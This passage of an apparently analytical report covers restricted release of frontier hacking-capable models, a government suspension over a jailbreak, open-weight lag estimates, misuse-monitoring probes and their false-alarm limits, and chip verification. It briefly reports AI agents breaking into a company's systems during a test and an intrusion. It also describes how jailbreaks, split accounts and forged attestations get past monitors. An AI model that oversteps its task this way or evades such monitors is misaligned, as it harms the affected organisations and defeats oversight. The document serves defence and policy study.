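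David Lindner, the security chief at Contrast Security, told Quiroz-Gutierrez that such a leak "was bound to happen", because thousands of people at the partner organisations probably had access. For example, if each of 2,000 people independently had a 0.1% chance of letting an outsider in, the chance of at least one leak would be about 86%.

Lindner also concluded that China must already have breached the model. That is possible, since an intelligence service has far more resources than a chat group, but the leak isn't evidence that one did. The group gained access only to a service that Anthropic could switch off, not to the model's weights. A small leak like this does much less damage than a stolen copy, and the restriction still kept the model from most criminals.

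In June Anthropic added about 150 organisations in more than 15 countries to Project Glasswing, including suppliers of power, water and healthcare. It estimated that a major attack on most of them could affect more than 100 million people. Each new partner can repair more software, but also adds people who might leak access. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) says that each newcomer first had to meet the company's security requirements.

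### From chosen partners to the public

On 9 June Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the public and Claude Mythos 5 to approved organisations. Both use the same underlying model, a successor to Mythos Preview, but Fable has safeguards against misuse in hacking and biology. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) notes that less than three months earlier the company had considered no existing safeguards sufficient.

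The change was even quicker than that, because on 2 June Anthropic had written that neither it nor, to its knowledge, any other developer had yet built robust enough safeguards. Anthropic and outside testers had spent thousands of hours attacking Fable's safeguards before the launch, so the company may have been waiting for the last results. Outsiders cannot tell whether the safeguards improved that much or the company became willing to accept more risk.

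Anthropic still used this arrangement in November for Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2. Filters examine each request to Fable. According to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2*, weaker models answer the requests that the filters flag, usually Opus 4.8 for hacking and Opus 5 for biology. By default Anthropic also keeps customers' data for 30 days to look for misuse, which is a drawback for customers with confidential material. Security teams and life scientists can apply for looser filters. Since October the programme for security teams has had three levels of access.

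Blocking dangerous abilities becomes more important as ordinary models improve. On CyScenarioBench, a hacking test, Mythos 5.1 scored 61.7%, while Opus 5.5, which Anthropic recommends for everyday work, scored 67.6% with its safeguards off. Restricting only the most powerful model would therefore have offered little protection by November, because anyone who got past the filters of a cheaper model on general sale could have used it for the same work.

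### Limits imposed by the US government

In June 2026 a US executive order called for a voluntary framework that would give the government access to the most advanced models up to 30 days before release. The order stated that it imposed no licensing requirement. But that same month, the government took two leading models off the market.

On 12 June, three days after launching Fable 5, Anthropic received an order to suspend access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for all foreign nationals, including its own foreign employees. It complied by switching off both models for everyone. Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models*, reports that the Commerce Department used export controls, which normally restrict the sale of sensitive goods and technology abroad. In *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5*, the law firm Greenberg Traurig called this the first known time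 the US had used export controls in this way.

The US government's order to suspend access to Fable 5 gave no specific reason. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic said it understood that the government had learned of a jailbreak, a way of getting past a model's safeguards. Anthropic said the jailbreak was narrow and revealed only a few minor flaws that were already known and that other public models could find. It argued that no developer can prevent every jailbreak, and that withdrawing models over narrow ones would "essentially halt all new model deployments" if the whole industry had to do it. It accepted that the government should be able to block unsafe releases, but through a fair and transparent process set out in law.

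This account comes from a company that was losing sales, and the government has not published its evidence. If the account is accurate, the government held Fable to a standard that no model could meet.

Commerce lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable returned the next day. Cybersecurity News (2026) reports that Anthropic had agreed to look for and report security risks, disclose malicious use of the two models, and work with the government on how it releases future models. Commerce kept the right to reimpose the controls. Anthropic also began working with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others on a common scale for jailbreak severity, according to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5*. Such a scale might prevent another dispute over whether a particular jailbreak justifies a shutdown.

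*US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) reports that OpenAI also released GPT-5.6 only to vetted partners at first, at the government's request. An October analysis in Lawfare describes the overall result as a licensing system in practice.

The shutdown shows how much control a developer keeps by not publishing weights. Anthropic could withdraw Fable from hundreds of millions of people in an evening, whereas no government order could have recalled a model people had already downloaded. Yet the government's voluntary framework reportedly does not yet cover open models, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*. It covers certain closed models, whose developers can already correct a mistake after release.

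### How long the delay lasts

Withholding one model does not stop other developers from building similar ones. In June, Anthropic expected many other companies to have models like Mythos Preview within six to 12 months, possibly without safeguards. Open-weight models matter most here because anyone can run them without the developer monitoring their use.

Several groups have estimated how far these models trail the best closed ones. AISI and its US counterpart, CAISI, tested GLM-5.2, which the Chinese company Z.ai released in June. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* collects the research group's estimates, including one for the later GLM-5.3. *How far behind are open models*, a post on the forum LessWrong, combines 17 tests of various abilities.

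| Estimate | What it measures | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | General ability | 4 months on average |
| CAISI | General ability of GLM-5.2 | About 6 months |
| CAISI | Hacking ability of GLM-5.2 | About 4 months |
| AISI, July 2026 | GLM-5.2 on 70 short hacking tasks | 4 months |
| AISI, July 2026 | GLM-5.2 on a long simulated attack | Just under 7 months |
| Epoch AI, October 2026 | Hacking ability of GLM-5.3 | 6–7 months |
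| *How far behind are open models* | Various abilities, public tests | 4–6 months |
| *How far behind are open models* | Various abilities, private tests | 8–10 months |

The longer lag on private tests suggests that public tests overstate open models' abilities, perhaps because developers can train on similar questions. AISI's simulated attack on a company network of about 20 machines had 32 steps and would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. GLM-5.2 did relatively worse on this simulation than on short tasks, but AISI considers this weaker evidence because it has few such simulations. The simulations also have no defenders trying to stop the attack.

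AISI found that open models' lag behind closed ones had shrunk from the six to 10 months it measured for models released between January and September 2025, but warned that this does not show how soon open models will match the large jump made by Mythos Preview. A lag of four to seven months from 7 April would have ended between early August and early November. GLM-5.3, released in August, may have fallen somewhat short of Mythos Preview. If it was six to seven months behind, the lag given by Epoch AI, it matched the best closed models of January or February.

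Restricting access may itself lengthen the lag. Some companies have allegedly trained leading open models on millions of answers from closed models, which requires access to those models. No one has measured how much difference restricting access makes.

### What has to happen in the meantime

A delay protects people only if there are fewer flaws left to exploit at the end of it. Suppose defenders repair a fraction *f* of the remaining flaws each month and add no new ones. After *L* months, the share still open is

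(1 − *f*)^*L*.

If defenders repair 10% of the remaining flaws each month, 53% of the original flaws are left after six months, compared with fewer than 5% if they repair 40% a month. Speeding up repairs this much removes far more flaws than extending the delay by a month or two, and a month's delay achieves nothing if nobody is repairing flaws.

Companies have so far repaired their own code quickly, but at the pace Anthropic's dashboard showed for open-source software, over 97% of the findings would still be open after a seven-month delay.

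Anthropic has shifted some of its support from finding flaws to repairing them. In August it announced $35 million in credits for organizations that help secure open-source software. In June, when Project Glasswing had about 200 partners, Anthropic estimated that hundreds of thousands of organizations and researchers would probably need the most advanced tools.

Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reports that Z.ai delayed publishing GLM-5.3's weights by only two weeks. The company had trained the model specifically to find security flaws, and gave selected security partners early access while it tested and strengthened the safeguards. Two weeks may be enough to patch a browser, but it is far less than the 90 days open-source maintainers usually get to fix a flaw. The safeguards may not last either, since anyone with the weights can try to remove them.

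### What restrictions cost defenders

Defenders and attackers often ask a model for the same things. To understand a break-in, an investigator may need to paste in the attacker's code and ask what it does. A filter can misclassify this as preparation for an attack. Hugging Face had this problem in July, when restrictions on a leading US model hampered the company's response to the intrusion by OpenAI's agents, so the company used GLM-5.2 instead.

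Verification programmes can reduce this problem, but only for organisations that apply before they need help. A company that discovers an intruder at night cannot wait for someone to approve its application.

The programmes also give a few companies a lot of influence over who is well defended. Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026) reports that organisations spent two months lobbying Anthropic for access to Mythos Preview, and that OpenAI also vets users for its stronger tools. Giving access first to the maintainers of widely used software is sensible, because each repair protects many users. It does less for a small business with its own unusual software, and Lindner expects AI-assisted attacks to hit smaller companies hardest.

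Withholding a model also reduces outside scrutiny. When only partners and a few government institutes can test it, most researchers cannot check the developer's claims about how dangerous or safe it is. The institutes' published results help, but they cover a small part of what independent researchers might examine.

Withholding a model from customers also does not remove the risks inside the company. The weights are still on its servers, where someone could try to steal them. The model can also do harm during the company's own work, as when an internal research model at Anthropic broke into a real company's application during a test. The public may not know such a model exists. Fortune first learned of Mythos because Anthropic had accidentally left details of it in a public database.

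### The dispute over open weights

People who favour restriction emphasise that publishing weights is irreversible. A developer can add filters to a closed model that turns out to be more dangerous than expected, or withdraw it, but an open model stays available to any criminal who wants it. They also expect attackers to benefit first. Papadatos, quoted by The Next Web, says that a ransomware gang can change tactics in a week but a hospital cannot. After the launch of GLM-5.3, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, warned that open models with leading hacking skills would probably "significantly accelerate the threat landscape", according to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*. OpenAI competes with those models, but GLM-5.3's successful attacks on Firefox support the warning.

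People who favour broad access reply that there are far more defenders than any company can vet. Clem Delangue, the head of Hugging Face, said that the systems that stop one attack can fend off millions more. His company depends on open models for its business, but it had also just used one to defend itself. An organisation can run an open model on its own machines without sending confidential data to anyone, and no provider or government can cut off its access, as happened to Fable's users in June. Open models are also cheaper. AISI calculated that, at the developers' advertised prices, hacking tasks that both models solved every time cost about $15 each with Claude Opus 4.6 and $6 with GLM-5.2. Attackers save the same money, but *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* suggests, based on early tests of other open models, that people may still be more alarmed than the threat warrants.

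The disagreement is mostly about whether defenders or attackers can make use of a new ability faster. Repairs currently take much longer than attacks, so there is a good case for giving the strongest hacking models to defenders first and keeping their weights private. The case weakens as open models catch up. Once anyone can download a model with a given ability, blocking that ability in a commercial service no longer keeps it from determined attackers, but it still hinders defenders who rely on the service. Developers should keep comparing their filters with what open models can already do, and relax those that block only abilities these models already provide.

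## How well does monitoring detect malicious use?

The filters on a released model will let some misuse through, and intruders will sometimes get into a company's own systems. Continuous monitoring can limit the harm, which depends largely on how soon someone notices and stops the activity. An intruder who needs weeks to find and copy valuable data gets little if caught on the first day.

In published tests, the best monitors catch most harmful requests and use a modest amount of extra computing. They are much worse at telling attackers from defenders doing the same work. Because attacks are rare, most alarms are usually false. There is no reliable public estimate of how much real misuse monitors catch.

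### From record to response

Monitoring has four steps. A system records activity, and a detector flags whatever looks suspicious. A person or another program then judges whether the suspicion is right. Finally, someone responds, for example by blocking a request, closing an account or disconnecting a machine. A failure at any step lets the attack continue. If each step works 90% of the time, independently of the others, all four work together only about 66% of the time (0.9^4).

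Companies can watch several layers of a system, which reveal different things.

| Layer | What the monitor records | What it can reveal | What it reveals poorly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network traffic | How much data moves, and where | Theft of large files; connections to unfamiliar machines | Misuse by paying customers |
| Accounts | Logins, payments, volume of use | Stolen credentials; groups of accounts under common control | A single account with ordinary habits |
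| Requests and answers | The text, or the model's internal state while it handles the text | Requests for help with an attack | Whether the user has permission to do the work |
| Actions of AI agents | Commands, tools and files | An agent attacking a system or exceeding its task | The purpose of a task that is part of a larger plan |

Monitoring can happen live or after the fact. Anthropic does both, using classifiers (smaller AI systems that can block a request as it arrives) and offline monitoring of past activity. Live monitoring can prevent harm, but it relies only on the evidence available so far. Reviewing weeks of activity provides much more evidence, but the attack may be over by then.

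### The base-rate problem

The base rate is the share of activity that is malicious. In *The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, Axelsson (1999) argued, contrary to earlier thinking, that when this share is very small, the limit on a detector's usefulness is how often it raises false alarms.

Suppose an AI service handles 10 million sessions, of which 100 are malicious. A detector catches 99% of the malicious ones and wrongly flags 0.1% of the rest:

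True alarms: 100 × 0.99 = 99

False alarms: 9,999,900 × 0.001 ≈ 10,000

The detector classifies about 99.9% of all sessions correctly, but only about 1% of its alarms are real. Catching every attack would add only one true alarm. For half the alarms to be real, the number of false alarms would have to fall to 99, which means cutting the false alarm rate a hundredfold, to about 0.001%.

In general, if *b* is the base rate, *c* the share of attacks the detector catches and *f* its false alarm rate, the share of alarms that are real is

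*bc* / (*bc* + (1 − *b*)*f*).

*Intrusion-Detection Policies for IT Security Breaches* describes a dilemma in which acting on every alarm is expensive because most are false, but ignoring the alarms makes the detector useless.

How much harm false alarms do depends on what happens after a request is flagged. Requests flagged by Fable 5's filters go to a weaker model, so 10,000 false alarms in 10 million sessions are a small nuisance. They would be intolerable if each one closed a customer's account. A company can therefore let a fairly inaccurate detector block single requests, but it needs much stronger evidence before it punishes anyone.

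False alarms are a worse problem with AI agents because the monitor checks them repeatedly during long tasks. *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies* (Gao, 2026) calculates that if each check has a 5% chance of a false alarm, and the checks are independent, ten checks have a 40% chance (1 − 0.95^10) of producing at least one. A company that measures false alarms per check may therefore badly underestimate how often it will interrupt an honest customer's task.

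Showing that a false alarm rate is very low also takes a lot of data. According to a formula Gao uses, a company needs at least 59 independent harmless examples to set an alarm threshold and be 95% confident that it keeps the false alarm rate below 5%. For a rate of 0.001%, the same formula gives about 300,000 examples. A large AI company has that many, but most outside researchers don't.

### A second review stage

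A second review can remove most of the false alarms. Suppose that, in the example above, a second reviewer confirms 95% of the true alarms and 1% of the false ones. That leaves 94 true alarms and 100 false ones, so nearly half of the remaining alarms are true.

The service now misses six attacks instead of one, and someone has to review about 10,100 sessions. At ten minutes each, one person would need roughly 1,700 hours, or most of a working year. If an AI does the second review, people examine only the 194 sessions that remain, which takes about 32 hours.

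The second stage helps only if it makes different mistakes from the first. If both stages misclassify an honest programmer's tool as malicious software, the second review will confirm the false alarm.

*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei et al., 2026) describes a two-stage system that Anthropic developed against misuse involving chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The first stage is a probe, a very small classifier that reads a model's activations, the numbers the model computes as it processes text. Because the model already computes these, the probe adds almost no computation. It passes suspicious exchanges to a separate language model, and the system combines the scores from both.

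In a month-long trial on real traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5, the probe sent about 5.5% of the traffic to the second stage, and the system flagged 0.05% of queries for refusal. An earlier system had refused 0.38% and increased compute by 23%. The new system used about a fortieth as much compute as a single language-model classifier run on all traffic. Cunningham and colleagues also found that the mistakes of the probe and the language model overlapped less than those of two language models, which helps the second stage correct the first stage's mistakes.

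A company can also combine flags from an account's sessions over time. Suppose a criminal uses one account for 50 sessions, and the monitor has only a 10% chance of flagging each one, while it flags 0.1% of an honest customer's sessions. If the company investigates any account with at least three flags in 50 sessions, it has an 89% chance of investigating the criminal and about a 0.002% chance of investigating the honest customer.

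This assumes that flags are independent, which is wrong for a security researcher whose ordinary work looks suspicious every day. It also lets an attack continue until the third flag. If a group spreads its work over many accounts, investigators first have to link them.

### The accuracy of current classifiers

In *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse*, Alfano, Stein and colleagues (2026) tested a probe for hacking misuse on Beam, a model made by their company, Reflection AI. They trained it on about a million passages from agent sessions, where each passage is a distinct request, action or explanation. The probe caught 93.1% of the harmful passages in new sessions, while the language model Kimi K3, used as a monitor, caught 72.7%.

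In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) compared probes for Google's Gemini model with language models that read the user's requests. They set the probes' alarm threshold by counting a false alarm on ordinary traffic as ten times worse than a missed attack, because real attacks are so rare. Google has since deployed probes of this kind.

| Monitor | Harmful material caught | Harmless material flagged | Computing cost |
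|---|---|---|---|
| Probe tested by Alfano and colleagues | 93% of harmful passages | 5.4% of harmless test sessions; 0.56% of ordinary coding sessions | 0.6% less output with an extra chip, up to 8% less without |
| Probe selected by Kramár and colleagues | 91% of short attack requests; 58% of disguised ones | 0.7% of coding requests; 6.7% of harmless security questions | Over 10,000 times cheaper than a language model |
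| Gemini 2.5 Flash in the same tests | 91% of short attack requests; 79% of disguised ones | 0.3% of coding requests; 14% of harmless security questions | A language model reads every request |

The two groups used different tests, so the first row is not directly comparable with the others. Kramár and colleagues got the best results by combining a probe with a language model that judged only the uncertain cases. With Gemini 2.5 Flash as the language model, the combination made fewer weighted errors than the language model alone and cost about a fiftieth as much.

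These are good results, but most alarms would still be false if malicious sessions are rare. Suppose 100 of 10 million sessions are malicious. If the probe in the first row flagged 0.56% of the harmless sessions, it would raise about 56,000 false alarms. Even if it also caught all 100 malicious sessions, only about one alarm in 560 would be real. A stricter setting flagged only 0.09% of the coding sessions, but that rate would still produce about 9,000 false alarms, and stricter settings miss more attacks. The probe is therefore much better suited to blocking requests or choosing what to review than to accusing customers.

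One of the language models that Alfano and colleagues tested flagged none of the 3,217 harmless coding sessions, but they calculate that its true false alarm rate could still be as high as 0.12%, which would mean 12,000 false alarms in 10 million sessions.

The 93.1% figure probably overstates how well the probe performs. An AI judge labelled the passages as harmful or harmless, and the test left out those the judge could not clearly label, which are presumably the hardest cases.

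In another test, Alfano and colleagues replayed attacks that an automated attacker had got past Beam's own safeguards. The success rate fell from 8.27% to 0.56% when attacks that the probe flagged by the end of the answer no longer counted as successes. But at least one attack still succeeded for 16 of 88 harmful tasks. The attacker also had no feedback from the probe, so it could not adapt to the probe as a determined person might.

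Monitors can also fail when operators set a score threshold for raising alarms. Gao tested a probe on a small agent that could receive malicious instructions through its tools. The probe scored a random harmful attempt above a random harmless one about 92% of the time. Yet it detected none of the 38 cases that included a harmful attempt at a threshold meant to keep false alarms to 5%. Two other monitors had false alarm rates of 19–20% at thresholds meant to give 10%. The test was small, but buyers should ask how many attacks a monitor catches at the false alarm rate they can tolerate.

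### Work that serves attack and defence

Monitors have the most trouble with requests that both attackers and defenders make. In the tests on Gemini, the selected probe flagged harmless security questions about ten times as often as coding requests. Examples of these questions include asking how a famous break-in worked and requesting a security review of one's own code.

Anthropic sorts hacking requests into four categories: prohibited uses, high-risk dual use, low-risk dual use and benign use. Making ransomware is prohibited, while fixing a known flaw is benign. High-risk dual use includes breaking into a system to test its security. Many professionals do this routinely, but criminals break into systems too. The difference is who is doing it and whether they have permission, and a request rarely contains reliable evidence of either.

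For Fable 5, Anthropic set the classifiers to block many requests that were probably harmless so that fewer harmful ones would get through. The Hacker News (2026) reported that the safeguards took effect in under 5% of sessions at launch. That figure includes correct blocks, so false alarms affected a smaller share of sessions, but Anthropic did not say how small.

The same trade-off appeared in June, when Anthropic trained a new classifier to stop the jailbreak that led to Fable 5's shutdown. The classifier blocked the jailbreak in over 99% of cases but also flagged more harmless coding and debugging. Anthropic later reduced this problem. It says Fable 5.1's safeguards raised fewer false alarms than Fable 5's did at launch, but were still more likely to trigger than Opus 5's.

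Better classifiers will help with badly worded but innocent requests, but they cannot determine whether a customer has permission to test a company's network if nothing in the conversation shows it. The AI company needs outside evidence for that, such as an application to its verification programme.

### Campaigns that monitoring caught

Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes a campaign by a group that Anthropic believes worked for the Chinese state. The group used Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, against about 30 organisations, including technology companies, financial institutions and government agencies, and broke into a handful of them. Claude did 80–90% of the tactical work, while people chose the targets and approved the main steps.

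The operators claimed to work for security firms that were testing defences, and each task they gave Claude looked legitimate on its own. Anthropic detected the campaign in mid-September 2025 because it went on for so long. At its peak the group made thousands of requests, several per second. Anthropic spent the next ten days working out the campaign's extent, closing accounts as it found them and warning victims.

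Monitoring ended this campaign but did not prevent the first break-ins. Anthropic's account gives no date for the start of the attack, so outsiders cannot calculate how long detection took.

In *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats*, Guru, Moix and Klein (2026) studied 832 accounts that Anthropic had banned for malicious hacking between March 2025 and March 2026. They scored how concerning each account was, based on the user, the help Claude gave and the possible damage. The share with a medium or higher score rose from 33% in the first half of the period to 56% in the second.

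The study also shows that the most dangerous users are hard to identify by counting suspicious techniques. The spying group received the maximum score of 100 but used only 30 known attack techniques, no more than some low-risk accounts did. It stood out because it had built software that let Claude carry out one stage of an attack after another. Guru and colleagues say Anthropic is developing ways to detect this kind of chaining.

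Anthropic's September 2026 report covers operations the company stopped between December 2025 and August 2026. Suspected members of ShinyHunters, a criminal group known for stealing data and demanding payment, used one customer's stolen key for about three weeks to attack other organisations. A political activist ran a campaign for a month entirely on stolen keys. Activity on a stolen key appears under an honest customer's name, and that customer may be the first able to notice it.

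Apart from one distillation case, none of the misuse in the report involved Fable or Mythos models. Anthropic attributes the lack of hacking cases involving these models partly to their stronger safeguards. That is plausible, but Fable had been on public sale for only about two of the nine months the report covers, so the comparison with older models is weak.

### Time to detection

Figures for ordinary computer intrusions give some idea of how long attackers go unnoticed. *M-Trends 2026* (Kutscher, 2026) summarises investigations in 2025 by Mandiant, a security company owned by Google. The median intrusion lasted 14 days before detection, up from 11 the year before. For espionage, the median was 122 days. The victim noticed first in 52% of cases, up from 43%, and learned of the intrusion from someone else in the rest.

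These figures leave out intrusions that nobody has found yet, so the true times are probably longer, especially for spies.

Whether 14 days is soon enough depends on how fast the attacker works. In an earlier example, a thief held back by an egress limit needed almost eight months to copy a compressed model. If the owner noticed after 14 days, the thief would have about 6% of it, compared with about half after 122 days. Slowing a theft and monitoring for it therefore work much better together than either does alone.

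Other thefts are too quick for this. Anthropic describes a breach of a software company that took hours from first access to bulk data theft. In another, the attackers went from a single stolen credential to full control of the victim's cloud systems in about three hours. Against attacks like these, a monitor is useful only if it triggers a response within minutes.

One criminal group often breaks in and passes the access to another, which does the serious damage. Kutscher reports that the median time between the break-in and the handoff fell from more than eight hours in 2022 to 22 seconds in 2025. He advises companies to treat even routine alerts about malicious software as urgent.

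That advice conflicts with the base-rate problem, since most routine alerts are false or trivial, and people who receive thousands of them soon stop paying attention. A sensible compromise is to automate responses that are easy to reverse and do little harm if the alarm was false, such as disconnecting an employee's laptop for an hour. Shutting down a whole service needs a person's judgement, though that person can be wrong, as OpenAI's staff were before the Hugging Face break-in.

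Companies that detect intrusions slowly also lose evidence. Some intruders have stayed hidden for nearly 400 days, but many companies delete their logs after 90. If one of these companies discovers an intrusion that long, it can no longer find out how the attacker got in or what they took in the first ten months. Keeping logs for longer solves this, but it requires more storage and reduces privacy.

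### The misuse that nobody counts

AI companies can report only the misuse they catch, so the 832 accounts in Anthropic's study could represent nine-tenths of the hackers using Claude or one-tenth. The study also leaves out some hackers Anthropic caught, because Guru and colleagues chose only accounts with enough detail to analyse.

Trends are uncertain for the same reason. Guru and colleagues acknowledge that better detection may explain part of the rise in higher-risk accounts. The published cases also do not show what ordinary misuse looks like, since Anthropic says it chose the most notable and novel ones for its September report. A company with poor monitoring would have fewer cases to publish, so a short threat report is not evidence that its service is safe.

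Mandiant reports how often victims notice an intrusion themselves, and a similar figure would be a better measure of an AI company's monitoring. The company could publish how many cases of misuse it found itself and how many it first heard about from victims, police or other companies. If outsiders kept bringing it cases it had missed, its monitoring would evidently be weak.

A company could also hire testers to stage attacks without warning its security team. Because it would know how many attacks took place, it could calculate the share it caught and how long each took to detect. The result would overstate how well monitoring detects real attacks if real attackers were more patient or skilled than the testers.

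## Who should monitor, and what lies beyond their reach?

An AI developer can monitor its own service, but an attacker may use a rival's service, rented chips or a downloaded model instead. Cloud providers, chip makers, customers and governments can each see some of what the developer misses. Identity checks on the largest users of computing power are feasible now, but reliable checks on what their chips compute will take years to develop. No proposal covers someone who runs a downloaded or stolen model on a few private machines.

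### What each watcher can see and stop

| Watcher | What it can see | What it can stop | Whom it answers to |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model's developer | Requests, answers and accounts on its own service | Single requests, accounts or the whole service | Its owners and customers; regulators, where the law gives them a role |
| The cloud provider | Who rents machines, how many, and how much data they send; sometimes the content | Any machine it rents out | Its owners; customers, by contract; regulators |
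| The chip maker | Who buys its chips; little about their later use | Sales and software updates | Its owners; export authorities |
| The customer | What its own staff and AI agents do | Its own accounts, keys and agents | Its owners and its own users |
| The state | Company reports, records it obtains by legal order, intelligence | Almost anything on its territory, by order or prosecution | Courts, legislators and voters, though much of its intelligence work is secret |

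These views complement each other. A developer can see a request to break into a network, but usually only the customer knows whether the user has permission. A cloud provider knows that a company has rented 5,000 chips, but may not know what the company is training on them.

AI developers have long decided for themselves what to tell others. The IAPS think tank report *Accelerating AI Data Center Security* noted that most AI companies had no duty to report security incidents. OpenAI judged that the attacker behind a significant breach in 2023 was acting alone, so it did not notify the authorities.

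The law has begun to change this. Since August 2025, the EU's AI Act has required developers of the most capable general-purpose models to reduce serious risks, report serious incidents and keep the models adequately secure. The Act presumes a model is in this group if its training took more than 10^25 calculations. It does not require cloud providers to check who their customers are. A California law that took effect in January 2026 also requires reports of certain safety incidents.

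### Monitoring computing power

Training a leading model takes thousands of AI chips and several months. Harack, Trager and colleagues argue in the 2025 Oxford report *Verification for International AI Governance* that chips are easier to control than data or algorithms because they are physical objects.

The simplest proposal is to make cloud providers verify who their large customers are, as banks do. The US Commerce Department proposed such a rule for foreign customers in January 2024. Nearly three years later, Microsoft's *AI Safety Can’t Wait* (2026) was still calling for wider "Know Your Customer" checks. Accounts of Microsoft's proposal differ on whom it would cover. The News International's *Microsoft urges US cloud providers to screen AI customers* (2026) describes screening clients who develop AI and reporting questionable behaviour. Giella's *Microsoft warns AI companies can’t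 be trusted to police themselves* (2026) describes checks on customers who access AI models, a group that could include far more people.

A weaker bill, the Cloud Security Act, would let providers voluntarily report suspected misuse to the Commerce Department, according to IANS's *Cloud bill targets China AI loophole* (2026).

Providers could start identity checks quickly because they already bill their customers. But a customer can give a false identity or split its work among providers. If checks began at 1,000 chips, someone could rent 900 from each of ten providers and use 9,000 without a check. To catch this, the providers would have to pool their records, creating one database of who is building what.

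Providers could also report unusual workloads. Power use may show whether chips are training a model or answering questions, according to the RAND working paper *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025). A provider could also question an AI company that claimed to be spending $1 billion on weather simulations. Baker and colleagues treat both checks as supplements because neither shows which model or data the customer is using.

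US lawmakers have focused on where chips are. On 8 December 2026 a senior House Republican released a defence bill with three chip measures, and the House could vote on the bill that week (Shepardson and Freifeld, 2026, *US House set to consider defense bill with new China chip restrictions*). One of the measures is the Chip Security Act (AIAIAI.FYI, 2026, *House defense bill adds AI Overwatch, Chip Security and Match Acts*). A House committee's March version of that act would give the government a year to require a way of detecting whether exported chips have been illegally diverted (quoted in Rehman, 2026, *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*).

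One way to check where a chip is would be to have it answer signals from a server at a known location. Signals cannot travel faster than light, so a reply within 10 milliseconds shows that the chip is no more than 1,500 kilometres away. Another way is to hold periodic audits. Rehman objects that a buyer could move chips before the auditors arrive unless the audits are random or at very short notice.

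The US semiconductor industry's association called the tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But Congressman Bill Foster, a sponsor of the bill, said Nvidia's representatives had privately told him that tracking was feasible, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). Nvidia put nothing in writing and did not comment. Even perfect tracking would show only where a chip is. A foreign company could still rent the chip over the internet, and the Cloud Security Act's sponsors want to close that gap.

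To find out what a chip is doing, a monitor would need the chip to attest to its work. *Hardware-Enabled Verifiability as a Data Center Security Property* (Aarne, 2025) proposes extending the attestation features of existing chips to whole data centres, with tamper-evident cameras and access controls, but says this needs more research and precise standards.

Baker and colleagues describe chips that would sign a certificate stating which code and data produced a model. A limited version exists. It is harder to stop the owner from deleting an inconvenient certificate, which requires security features that the chip's owner cannot defeat. Such features have a poor record. Intel reports that researchers found 55 vulnerabilities in its own and AMD's in 2024. Some flaws cannot be repaired after manufacture, and replacing 4 million AI chips at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion.

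### Verification between states

Two countries that agreed to limit dangerous AI development would each want proof that the other was complying. Baker and colleagues divide verification into four tasks. Inspectors must confirm that a country did the work it declared, that this work followed the rules, that the declared data centres did no other work, and that there are no hidden data centres.

A country that wants to cheat will do so in the way inspectors are least likely to detect. If inspectors have a 90% chance of catching a violation in three of their tasks but only a 30% chance of finding a hidden data centre, the country will build a hidden data centre, and its chance of being caught will be about 30%.

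Baker and colleagues propose six layers of verification, each of which could in principle cover all four tasks.

| Layer | How it would work | State of development in 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Features built into AI chips | Chips sign records of their own work | Partly available, but probably possible to circumvent |
| Network taps | Devices sample the data passing between chips and compare it with the declared work | Needs research; the strongest versions need redesigned hardware |
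| Power and other sensors | Inspectors check whether declared work explains all the activity | Unsolved technical problems |
| Whistleblower programmes | Staff report violations confidentially | Largely ready |
| Interviews | Inspectors question staff and look for inconsistencies | Largely ready |
| National intelligence | States spy on each other | Already in use |

Methods that rely on people could be used now because they need no new technology, but nobody knows how well they would work. OpenAI named 287 contributors to GPT-4. If each had an independent 1% chance of reporting a violation, the chance of at least one report would be about 94%. With a carefully chosen team of 20, it would be 18%. AI may also reduce the number of people a project needs. Better lie detectors would make interviews more reliable, but governments could abuse them, so Baker and colleagues do not recommend developing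 them.

Whistleblowers may get some support sooner through export law. In May 2026 the Senate passed a bill to reward and protect people who report export violations, according to Congress Docket's *Stop Stealing our Chips Act*.

Harack and colleagues judged that states could not yet verify compliance with rules about what data centres compute, but probably could after five years of serious effort. They expected new features inside chips to take several years to reach enough data centres, whereas separate monitoring devices might take only months. The estimate of months looks optimistic for a complete system, because Baker and colleagues think such a system might need a device for every AI chip, which means making and installing millions.

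In the Oxford design, a country's data centre would produce a cryptographic commitment, a short string that fixes the contents of a file without revealing them. The country would later send the encrypted file to a neutral data centre that both sides had built and inspected. The commitment would prove the file was the original. The other country's secret tests would then run on the file, and only the results would leave the neutral data centre.

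One version of this design uses the confidential computing features already in AI chips. Three months after the report appeared, TEE.fail showed that someone with physical access could forge the attestations these features rely on. Harack and colleagues had already assumed that both countries would inspect the hardware and monitor it continuously. The attack makes this inspection and monitoring essential, and both would be much harder to carry out across thousands of ordinary data centres than in one neutral building.

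### The conflict with privacy

A monitor needs to see what many users have good reasons to hide. A law firm may insist that an AI service delete its conversations immediately, and a hospital may want confidential computing so that the cloud provider cannot read patients' records. Both protections also help criminals. A service that deletes everything can still filter requests as they arrive, but it cannot later connect the steps of an attack if each step seemed harmless on its own. EU data protection law also bars companies from keeping personal data longer than they need it.

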